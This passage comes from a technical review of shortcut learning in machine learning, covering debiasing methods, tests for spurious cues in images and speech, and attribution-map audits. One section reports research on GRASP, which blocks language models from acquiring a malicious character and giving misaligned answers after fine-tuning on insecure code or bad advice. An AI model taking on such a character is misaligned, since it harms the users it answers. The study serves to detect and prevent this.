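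However, Liu and colleagues chose the time limit and the number of repeats using a validation set with group labels, and found those labels essential. So someone still had to name the shortcut, although labelling a small validation set takes much less work than labelling all the training data.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), use the biased model to create environments:

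1. Train a reference model, usually with standard training.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that IRM's penalty for the reference model is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" (EIIL) proves that if the reference model relies only on a spurious feature, splitting the examples by whether that feature agrees with the label violates invariance as much as any split can. There is no such guarantee if the reference model uses a mixture of core and spurious features. EIIL failed in the colour world because the reference model relied mainly on colour, which was the core feature there, so EIIL taught the new model to ignore colour.

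### Two shortcuts learned at different times

These methods also have a problem when there are two shortcuts. Suppose the biased model relies only on the background in UrbanCars, the set of car images with a planted background and object. It will misclassify the images whose background doesn't match the car. Repeating those images in training has the same weakness as group DRO with background labels alone, because the object still matches the car in most of them and the next model can keep relying on it. EIIL has the same problem. The object would match the car 95% of the time in both of the environments EIIL creates, so by IRM's test it would look as stable as the car itself.

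The shortcut the biased model follows depends on when its training stops. Li and colleagues measured how often a standard network's answers matched each feature on images where the features were unrelated. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the answers matched the background 82.6% of the time, the object 60.6% and the car 55.2%. After two epochs, they matched the background and the object about 71% of the time each.

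The methods gave these results, with gaps in percentage points:

| Method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2 | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| JTT, one epoch | 95.9 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 95.5 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| JTT, two epochs | 94.6 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
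| EIIL, two epochs | 95.5 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

Stopping the biased model's training after one epoch reduced the background gap and increased the object gap. Stopping after two epochs did the reverse. Li and colleagues explain this by the order in which the network learns the shortcuts. That fits the one-epoch results well, but it's less clear why using a biased model that follows both cues equally should reduce only the object gap.

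Reliance also grew less than the larger gaps suggest. Averaged over both kinds of background, standard training's accuracy is 33 points lower when the object is misleading than when it matches the label. The difference is also 33 points with one-epoch EIIL and falls to 23 with one-epoch JTT. Only Learning from Failure increases it, to 36. The two-epoch versions left the background's overall effect about the same or slightly smaller. On UrbanCars, then, most of these methods left the other shortcut in place. They made its effect more visible by removing the accidental help that the first shortcut had sometimes given.

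Digits with two misleading colours show a stronger case of amplification. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, coloured the left and right halves of the background separately. The left colour matched the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%. They used these images to test their method, DebiAN, which is designed to find several shortcuts over the course of training.

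DebiAN alternates between two networks. For images that share a label, the discoverer looks for a division into two groups that makes

|P₁ − P₂|

as large as possible, where P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities that the classifier gives the correct label in each group. A separate penalty stops the discoverer from putting every image in one group. The classifier then trains with up to twice the usual weight on images from the group where it does worse. As the classifier corrects one weakness, the discoverer can move on to another.

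| Method | Both colours agree | Only right misleads | Only left misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100% | 97.1% | 27.5% | 5.2% |
| Learning from Failure | 99.6% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% |
| EIIL | 100% | 97.2% | 70.8% | 10.9% |
| DebiAN | 100% | 95.6% | 76.5% | 16.0% |

Learning from Failure replaced one shortcut with the other almost completely. Its biased network learned only the left colour, and the main network then relied on the right colour instead. The right colour's average effect on accuracy rose from 13 points to 94. As in the three-cue example, this rise could have happened without any increase in the right colour's weight.

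DebiAN had the best average accuracy, at 72.0% compared with 57.4% for standard training. But it still failed on most images where both colours were misleading, and the right colour's average effect rose to 32 points as the left colour's fell. On UrbanCars, DebiAN made almost no difference, with gaps of 14.9, 10.5 and 69.0 points. This may be because the classifier fitted nearly all the training images early, which would leave the discoverer few differences to find.

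DebiAN can still reveal weaknesses that people might not think to check for. On photographs of rooms, its discoverer separated indoor from outdoor restaurants, and the standard classifier did worse on the outdoor ones. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier relied on a shortcut.

### Why did Learning from Failure work on Biased MNIST?

Learning from Failure did much better on Biased MNIST, the digits with seven planted shortcuts. Shrestha and colleagues found that it reached 56.6% accuracy, compared with 42.0% for standard training, and beat all five methods that had cue labels. The gaps for individual cues were also relatively small, so the method apparently reduced the model's reliance on several shortcuts at once.

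The strength of the shortcuts is probably an important difference between Biased MNIST and UrbanCars. Each cue in Biased MNIST matches the digit in only 70% of training images. If a biased network relies on several cues, it will tend to make mistakes on images where several of them mislead together, and such images are common. Giving these images more weight penalizes reliance on all of those cues. In UrbanCars, when one shortcut causes a mistake, the other shortcut nearly always works on that image.

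Tuning may also have contributed. Shrestha and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation images in which the cues were uninformative, and Learning from Failure was sensitive to its settings. On CelebA's photographs of celebrities, the usual value of one setting, q, gave 86% accuracy in the rarest group but poor accuracy in the others. Even after tuning, the method averaged 77.8% across groups, below standard training's 80.3%. But tuning can't fully explain the contrast with UrbanCars, because Li and colleagues also used balanced validation images there, at least to decide when to stop training.

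Biased MNIST therefore shows that one of these methods can reduce reliance on several unnamed shortcuts if each shortcut fails often enough in the training data. Natural shortcuts may not fail that often. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network with Learning from Failure, JTT, EIIL and DebiAN, none of the four methods reduced the drop in accuracy caused by adding a watermark. Accuracy fell by 25.4 points with standard training, about 26 with three of the methods and 33.5 with EIIL.

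### Finding a shortcut in the weights

A newer method gets its extra information from what a model learned before it was trained on data containing the shortcut. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. If that dataset consists of insecure computer code written as though by someone hiding malicious intent, the model may learn the malicious character along with the code, and then give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Here the insecure code is the task and the malicious character is the spurious feature.

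The method, GRASP, examines the matrix ΔW that fine-tuning adds to each of the model's weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. GRASP treats the strongest pattern as the shortcut. Three assumptions justify this:

- The spurious feature pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, with only the size of the push varying.
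- The task is complex, so its effect is spread fairly evenly over many directions.
- The link between the spurious feature and the task surprises the original model, so learning it takes much larger changes than learning the task.

Let u₁ and v₁ be the output and input directions of the strongest pattern, and u_S and v_S the true directions of the spurious feature, all of length one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that

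|u₁·u_S| × |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m/(s√r) − ε.

Here s is the average strength of the spurious push, m is the overall size of the average task push, and r is the number of directions the task is spread over. The last term, ε, shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. The left side equals 1 when GRASP has found the spurious directions exactly.

If the spurious push is five times as strong as the task's push and the task is spread over 16 directions, the bound is 0.9 with plenty of data. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task is spread over only four directions, the bound is zero, which guarantees nothing because the left side can't be negative. More data reduces ε but not the error from a simple task or a weak shortcut.

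Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard the empty guarantee as appropriate when no spurious feature dominates. But the procedure still returns a strongest pattern in that case, and the pattern could be part of the task itself. They suggest checking whether it is much stronger than the next one and using subject knowledge to decide whether to remove it. This requires a person to judge the pattern the method has found, but not to think of one beforehand.

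After finding the pattern, GRASP discards the fine-tuned weights and starts again. At each step, it subtracts the part of the update that lies along the pattern:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

This prevents fine-tuning from adding reliance on the pattern but leaves whatever the original model had already learned about it. A second theorem shows that, under the same assumptions and with enough data, this removes nearly all of the push toward the spurious pattern and at most a fraction of order 1/√r of the push toward the task.

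In the experiments on insecure code, ordinary fine-tuning of a model with 32 billion parameters led to misaligned answers on 4.0% of general questions excluding incoherent answers, and 59.1% including them. GRASP reduced both figures to zero. The model still wrote insecure code on 92.3% of test prompts, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried finding the direction from answers labelled as aligned or misaligned. With this method, 0.6% of coherent answers were misaligned after one epoch, but the figure was back up to 3.3% after two. They think the model found new directions in which to encode the same character. If so, blocking one representation of a shortcut can lead a model to represent the same shortcut in another way, as well as to learn a different shortcut.

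The other two tests used a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. When the model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, a difference of fewer than 20 answers out of 800. Ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning documents, raised the model's probability of giving a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.397. Both versions of fine-tuning lowered the quality score for financial advice, from 1.69 on a five-point scale to 0.99 with GRASP and 0.77 without it.

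Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where their assumptions were plausible, and they tracked one unwanted trait in each test. They also extend the identification theorem to a spurious feature with several directions, provided that even its weakest direction is stronger than any single direction of the task. But the extension assumes that all the spurious directions grow and shrink together from one example to the next. Two independent shortcuts, such as the background and object in UrbanCars, would not do this. If one were much stronger than the other, GRASP with a single direction might remove the stronger one and leave the weaker one in the model.

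## How is a repair tested, and what does a pass show?

The most direct way to test a repair is to change the cue and see whether the model's predictions change. Researchers can also leave the inputs alone and compare accuracy between groups or between datasets. Each design has its own blind spots:

| Test | What changes | What researchers measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the cue | Inputs that lacked the cue now have it | Share of predictions that change | Other cues, and other forms of the same cue |
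| Deleting the cue | Inputs that had the cue now lack it | Share of predictions that change | Errors that occur only when the cue is present and misleading |
| Reversing the correlation | The cue accompanies the wrong label in the test data | Fall in accuracy | Which cue is responsible, if several are reversed together |
| Balancing the groups | Every combination of label and cue counts equally | Average or worst-group accuracy | Cues that nobody used to define the groups |
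| Using another source | The test data come from somewhere else | Fall in accuracy | Shortcuts that both sources share |

### Changing the cue

When researchers add or delete a cue, they often report the flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes. They can also put the cue where it will mislead the model. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes chest X-rays with a planted symbol for each of five labels. In one test set, a label's symbol appears on every X-ray with that label, and in another it appears on every X-ray without that label. A model that depends on the symbol will do very well on the first set and very badly on the second. Bissoto and colleagues' reversed test set for skin lesions worked similarly, but with seven natural artefacts at once.

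Deleting the cue is a weaker test than reversing it. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021), one planted shortcut was a three-pixel line, red for one class and blue for the other, in 30% of the training images. The test images had a line of the usual colour for their class, a line of the wrong colour or no line. A network trained on these images has to learn something else to classify the 70% without a line. It could then do well on test images without a line but still classify by the line's colour when there is one, and a test that only deleted the line would miss this.

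Edits can also raise false alarms, because a large change to an image may affect the prediction even if it removes no shortcut. Alavi checked for this with placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When the test compared suspected shortcuts only with minor changes such as cropping, it flagged 10 of 30 placebos. Using placebos as the comparison eliminated these false alarms.

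Flip rates can miss a shortcut if the model has another that supports the same answer. Suppose the core feature has a weight of 3, two shortcuts have weights of 2 each, and all three point to the correct label, for a total of 7. Reversing either shortcut lowers the total to 3, so the answer stays the same. Reversing both lowers it to −1, and the answer becomes wrong.

Alavi encountered this problem with eight shortcuts planted in photographs of cats and dogs. A test based on whether the model's answer flipped found none of them in three of five training runs. A test that measured how far the model's score moved, even when the answer stayed the same, found all eight.

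### Comparing groups

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy(g).

The majority-minority difference, which Shrestha and colleagues used on Biased MNIST, is a version of the accuracy gap for one cue at a time:

difference for cue j = accuracy where j has its usual value for the label − accuracy where it does not.

Worst-group accuracy can hide which of two cues is at fault. Imagine one model that always follows the background in UrbanCars and another that always follows the object:

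| | Both agree | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the background | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the object | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both models have a worst-group accuracy of zero. If the four columns count equally, the majority-minority difference for the background is 100 points for one model and zero for the other, and the reverse is true for the object. These differences show which cue a model uses only if the cues are independent in the test data. If the background and object were usually misleading in the same images, a model that used only the background would also show a large difference for the object.

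Worst-group accuracy can rise while accuracy on another group falls, as on UrbanCars. Alavi's bird photographs had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. A repair aimed at the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Alavi therefore recommends reporting accuracy for every group.

A small difference for one network may not carry over to another. On Biased MNIST, Shrestha and colleagues found differences of only 2.2 to 8.7 points for the digit's position. When they added layers that gave the network information about where things were in the image, the differences grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. The original network could hardly use the position cue, even though it was in the data.

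### Data from another source

Testing on data from elsewhere can expose a shortcut that nobody has listed, as long as the new data lack the correlation. Ferrer and colleagues recommend it for this reason. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous response to infection. Hospitals used it based on its developer's internal validation, but it performed substantially worse in an independent test.

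A drop in performance on data from a second source doesn't identify the cause, since the patients, the equipment and the way doctors record the disease may also differ. A good result is ambiguous too, because the model may be using a shortcut that works in both sources. Patient positioning was one such shortcut in DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray datasets.

### Testing input that should carry no information

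Another kind of test does not require researchers to name the cue. They check whether a classifier can predict the label from a part of the input that should be unrelated to it. For speech recordings, Ferrer and colleagues suggest using the silences.

Other researchers had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silences in one collection, the Pitt corpus. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, looked for similar problems in five more collections. They measured performance by the weighted F1 score, which combines how many of a classifier's positive answers are correct with how many true cases it finds, averaged over the labels. A perfect score is 1. With features from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model, the scores were:

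| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence | Full, noise reduced | Silence, noise reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
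| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The UCLASS result is the easiest to interpret, because silence should reveal the recording site. For TORGO, *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases* (2022) had already concluded from a similar test that classifiers may be learning the recording environment instead of the disorder.

The evidence from the other collections is weaker. About 76% of the people in DAIC-WOZ are not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The silences scored about the same, 0.67 and 0.66, with the two other sets of features that Jouaiti and Ma tried. The test groups were also small, with only about 20% of the speakers, or about three people in TORGO and seven in MDVR-KCL.

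In NeuroVoz, every participant reportedly used the same equipment in the same conditions, yet the silences seemed to carry some information. With the two other sets of features, noise reduction lowered the score for silences to roughly chance, from 0.71 to 0.54 and from 0.68 to 0.48. The full recordings still scored 0.68 and 0.71, which could come from symptoms in the speech or from the leftover recording traces that Ferrer and colleagues warn about.

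A silence can also contain relevant information, since breathing and long pauses may be symptoms. The researchers therefore have to judge what legitimate evidence the silence could contain.

When patients and healthy controls differ in age, gender or accent, Ferrer and colleagues suggest training a classifier on those characteristics alone and using its score as the baseline. A speech model that scores no higher may only be detecting those characteristics.

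### Negative controls in epidemiology

Epidemiologists use similar tests, called negative controls, to check whether an apparent effect of a treatment is due to something else. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains one version, the negative-control outcome. In the framework it describes for detecting bias, the exposure under study must not cause this outcome, and the outcome must be subject to the same sources of bias as the outcome of interest.

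*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* gives an example from research on flu vaccines in older people. Vaccinated people were less likely to go to hospital, but the association was virtually the same before the flu season as during it. A vaccine can't prevent flu that isn't circulating, so healthier people had probably been more likely to get vaccinated.

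The silence test has the same logic. The disease should not affect the background noise, but the microphone and room affect silence and speech alike. Noise reduction can undermine the test because it may clean the silences more thoroughly than the speech, so the silences would no longer share the bias that the researchers are looking for.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that a negative-control result near zero can't prove that there is no confounding, because two biases may cancel out or the sample may be too small. A small bias in the control can also accompany a large one in the relationship of interest. A positive result doesn't necessarily indicate confounding, since measurement error or the selection of participants could also produce it.

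### Whether the model uses the cue

A successful silence test shows that a cue exists in the data, but a model that hears the whole recording may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the cue and test that model.

*Beyond Decodability* (Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease from speech by adding noise or reverberation to the recordings. Background noise did not differ significantly between patients and healthy people in the data, while reverberation did in the training recordings. But adding noise changed far more predictions than adding reverberation. The gap was largest for a classifier that used features from an early layer of the speech model, where noise changed 51% of predictions and reverberation changed 8%. A statistical comparison of the two groups would have drawn attention to reverberation, even though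 noise affected the predictions more.

However, these flips don't prove that the classifiers had learned to use noise as a shortcut. Loud noise also hides speech, so even a classifier that used only the speech would make mistakes.

A model may also encode a cue without using it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a test for this and applied it to networks that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The cue was the patient's age. Their method works as follows:

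1. Train a network with a shared body and two outputs, one for effusion and one for age. A setting controls whether the age output encourages the body to encode age or discourages it. The researchers used 25 settings and trained five networks with each.
2. Freeze the body of each network and train a simple new predictor of age on its features. A smaller average error means that the network encodes more information about age.
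3. Measure unfairness by how steeply the network's error rates change with age. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade (e^0.1 = 1.105).
4. Check whether unfairness changes with the amount of age information across the 125 networks.

To see whether the test worked, the researchers also removed examples from the training data to create one dataset with a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion, and another with almost none. They then applied the test to acne in a network that classifies skin conditions:

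| Task and training data | Correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, larger age difference | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | −0.177 | 0.075 |

A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age tended to be fairer. The test gave a strong result when the researchers had strengthened the shortcut, and none when they had balanced the ages. Measuring only how well the networks encoded age would have been misleading, because among networks that encoded it about equally well, performance varied by 47% per decade after training on the data with the larger age difference, but by only 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

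Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the main reason for the acne network's unfairness, although patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average and the network encoded age strongly. That conclusion seems less secure than the effusion results, because the correlation between age and acne is not much weaker than the one they count as a shortcut in the original effusion data. Their method doesn't measure how strong a shortcut is. It tests one named attribute at a time and needs patient records of that attribute.

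### How quickly the test data run out

Suppose that k two-valued cues each agree with the label 95% of the time, independently of one another. All of them mislead together in 0.05^k of cases:

| Number of cues | How often all mislead | Expected number in 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.06 |

With two cues, the 25 images give only a rough estimate. If the model's true accuracy on such images is 50%, the measured accuracy could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. With four cues, a researcher would need 16 million images to expect 100 in which all four mislead.

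The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of cues. Each cue can either agree with the correct label or mislead, so twenty cues have 2^20 combinations, just over a million. Cues that share a source, such as two marks from the same scanner, will mislead together more often than independent cues would, but a researcher who doesn't know about the marks can't look for those cases.

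Editing images can supply missing combinations, but only for cues that someone has named. Missing combinations can also be a problem in training. According to *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023), existing repair methods did no better than standard training on a synthetic task whose training data lacked some combinations.

### What a clean result rules out

Imagine that a researcher adds a patch to 300 photographs and no prediction changes. If the true flip rate is r, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

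r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 trials, the limit is 0.99%. The limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. At a clinic that examines 100,000 lesions a year, a flip rate of 1% would change 1,000 predictions.

This limit applies only to that patch, added in that way to photographs like those in the test. It doesn't cover a ruler or a patch of another colour. It also assumes that each edit worked. With Alavi's text-guided editor, as few as 14% of the accepted edits did. At that rate, only 42 of 300 edits would count as trials, and the limit would rise to about 7%.

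The trials must also be independent. Reinke and colleagues, who compiled a list of validation errors with 92 experts, found that ignoring the structure of surgical videos can lead researchers to understate uncertainty. Three hundred frames from one operation provide much less evidence than one frame from each of 300 operations.

Alavi turns flip rates into a bound on a model's error. Let e be its error on ordinary data, c the share of predictions that change after one type of edit, and d an upper limit on the share of edits that accidentally altered the core feature. Leaving out allowances for sampling error, the error on any mixture of original and edited images is at most

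e + c / (1 − d).

If e is 5%, c is 4% and d is 10%, the bound is 9.4%. The bound assumes that edits that pass the check are typical of the data as a whole. On bird photographs, it held but was loose. It was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. The bound does not cover images with several edits at once, or cues that nobody edited.

### Choosing settings on an incomplete validation set

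Repair methods have settings, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty, and developers choose them by comparing models on validation data. Their choice depends on how much each group counts. Shrestha and colleagues describe this with

Acc(α) = Σ p(g)^α × accuracy(g) / Σ p(g)^α,

where p(g) is group g's share of the data. When α is 1, this is ordinary accuracy, and when α is 0, every group counts equally.

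Suppose two groups make up 95% and 5% of the data. One model scores 99% on the larger group and 60% on the smaller, while another scores 94% and 88%. The first model has higher ordinary accuracy, 97.1% to 93.7%, but the second scores higher when the groups are weighted equally, 91% to 79.5%. When Shrestha and colleagues varied α on CelebA's celebrity photographs, accuracy on the rarest group varied most for group DRO and two other methods that use cue labels. They recommend that researchers disclose whether they chose settings using data that resembled the test set.

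Even methods that train without cue labels often need them to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group information for this selection. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) proposes a score, the Price of Unawareness, for the worst-group accuracy that developers lose by selecting models without that information.

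A validation set labelled for only one cue can still favour a model that relies on another. Li and colleagues tested group DRO with background labels on UrbanCars. A validation set with only background labels would have combined images where only the background was misleading with the much rarer images where both the background and the object were. Accuracy on this combined group would have appeared to rise from 79.6% to 89.2%, and the developer would not have seen that accuracy fell from 86.4% to 69.1% on images where only the object was misleading.

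*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) infers environments in the validation data and selects the model that does well across them. It reports nearly the best possible worst-group accuracy without group labels. But if the inferred environments differ in only one of two shortcuts, a model that relies on the other shortcut could still do well in all of them.

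## Can inspecting a trained model reveal shortcuts nobody suspected?

Researchers can edit a cue and check whether the predictions change only if somebody has already thought of that cue. Otherwise, they can inspect the trained model with methods that explain its predictions, and hope to notice something odd. Inspection has led to some well-known discoveries, but these reveal little about how many other shortcuts the same methods would miss. To measure that, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know.

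### Models with a known flaw

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on three sets of images: hand X-rays in five stages of growth, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty might carry the tag.

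To confirm that a model relied on its cue, they took images that lacked the cue and that the model assigned to some other class. The spurious score is the share of these images that move into the cue's class when the researchers add the cue:

spurious score = P(prediction with the cue is class j | prediction without the cue is not class j).

If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays makes the model label 90 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as reliant on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. Models in between counted as neither. A shortcut that changed 30% of predictions could do a lot of harm in a hospital, and would presumably be harder to find than the ones in this experiment.

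The study tested two other kinds of explanation besides attribution maps. In TCAV, a version of concept activation, a person supplies examples of a concept, such as X-rays with tags. The method finds the direction in the model's internal representation that separates these examples from other images, then estimates how strongly the score for a class depends on that direction. Training-point ranking orders the training images by their influence on the model's error for one test image.

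Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between explanations in three ways. For a known cue, they compared the reliant model's explanation of an image containing the cue with an ideal explanation that credits only the cue, so high similarity is good. For an unknown cue, the "cause for concern" measure compares the reliant and clean models' explanations of images without the cue. High similarity is bad because the explanations would not reveal the flaw. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' explanations of images with the cue. High similarity is bad here too, because a clean model would appear to rely on the cue.

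### What the explanations revealed

For attribution maps, the researchers measured visual similarity on a scale where identical images score 1. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The results for hand X-rays, with four ways of making the maps, were:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
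|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, clean model compared with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The maps highlighted the tag reasonably well when it was in the image, but they were poor at showing that the model relied on the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

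The third row, a variant of the false-alarm measure, is the most worrying for anyone who uses these maps, because a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model used it. Clean models ignored the tag, but their maps still gave it considerable weight. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of clean models matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of models that relied on the tag (0.71).

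Guided backpropagation worked best when the tag was known, but it also produced the most similar maps for clean models and models that relied on the tag. This may be because methods of this type can produce maps that barely depend on the network's upper layers, as earlier studies had found.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown tag. However, for three of the four methods, the cause-for-concern figures show only weak similarity between the reliant model's maps and the clean model's, so the maps did differ even without a tag in the image. But an auditor rarely has a clean model for comparison, and a slightly unusual map of a hand is unlikely on its own to make anyone suspect hospital tags.

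Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied examples of them, but not the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between models that relied on the shortcut and models that didn't. Someone who doesn't think to test "hospital tag" as a concept would therefore get no warning from testing the medical ones.

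The ACE method is meant to avoid this problem by cutting images into segments and treating recurring segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Training-point ranking worked if the test image contained the cue. When a model relied on the cue, more of the training images ranked most influential for such a test image also contained it. But the share of top-ranked images from the test image's own class, a common measure of ranking quality, rose too. Someone who didn't notice the cue could have taken this as a sign that the model was working well.

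### Could people spot the flaw?

In a separate study, 200 people judged a model that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw explanations of one kind and others saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

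| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants did not conclusively reject the reliant model with any of the methods. With a warning, only those using TCAV did.

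The explanations may have had some effect, though. Unwarned participants who saw either SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave the shortcut-reliant model a median rating one point lower than the clean model, while those who saw no explanations rated the two equally. Some participants may have sensed that something was wrong. Those who saw training-point rankings gave both models lower ratings, so that method may only have made people more cautious. Experienced auditors might also do better than this group, a quarter of whom were unfamiliar with machine learning.

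### Shortcuts that inspection has found

These results seem to conflict with cases in which attribution maps did reveal an unsuspected shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one such case from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of everyday objects. For some horse pictures, the maps for an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had little effect on a neural network fine-tuned on the same collection.

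The tag was visible and common, which made it relatively easy to find. If a fifth of the images in a class contain a cue, someone who looks at ten random images from that class has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only 1% contain it, the chance is about 10%. Adebayo and colleagues' cause-for-concern measure covers only images without the cue, so it is a stricter test than an auditor with access to the training data would face.

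Looking through maps one at a time is also slow and unreliable. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps:

1. Make an attribution map for each image in a class, and usually shrink the maps to speed up the comparison.
2. Calculate how similar each pair of maps is. One common formula is s = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two maps and σ controls how quickly similarity falls. Maps one σ apart have a similarity of 0.61, and maps three σ apart have a similarity of 0.01.
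3. Put the similarities in a matrix S and calculate the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D contains each map's total similarity to the others. If the maps form k completely separate clusters, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. Real clusters overlap, so the researcher looks for a large gap after the first few small eigenvalues.
4. Look at the images and maps in each cluster, and judge whether the feature they highlight is a legitimate basis for the prediction.

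The horse photographs fell into four clusters. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one cluster, and hurdles and other surroundings in another. In the remaining two, they highlighted the source tag, in upright pictures in one and wide pictures in the other.

The result for aeroplanes was more impressive because it revealed a shortcut that nobody had suspected. The neural network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. SpRAy showed unusually distinct clusters for aeroplanes, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

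*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) also uses SpRAy and traces a shortcut to another routine processing step, in which software removes the skull from a brain scan.

### When clustering the maps fails

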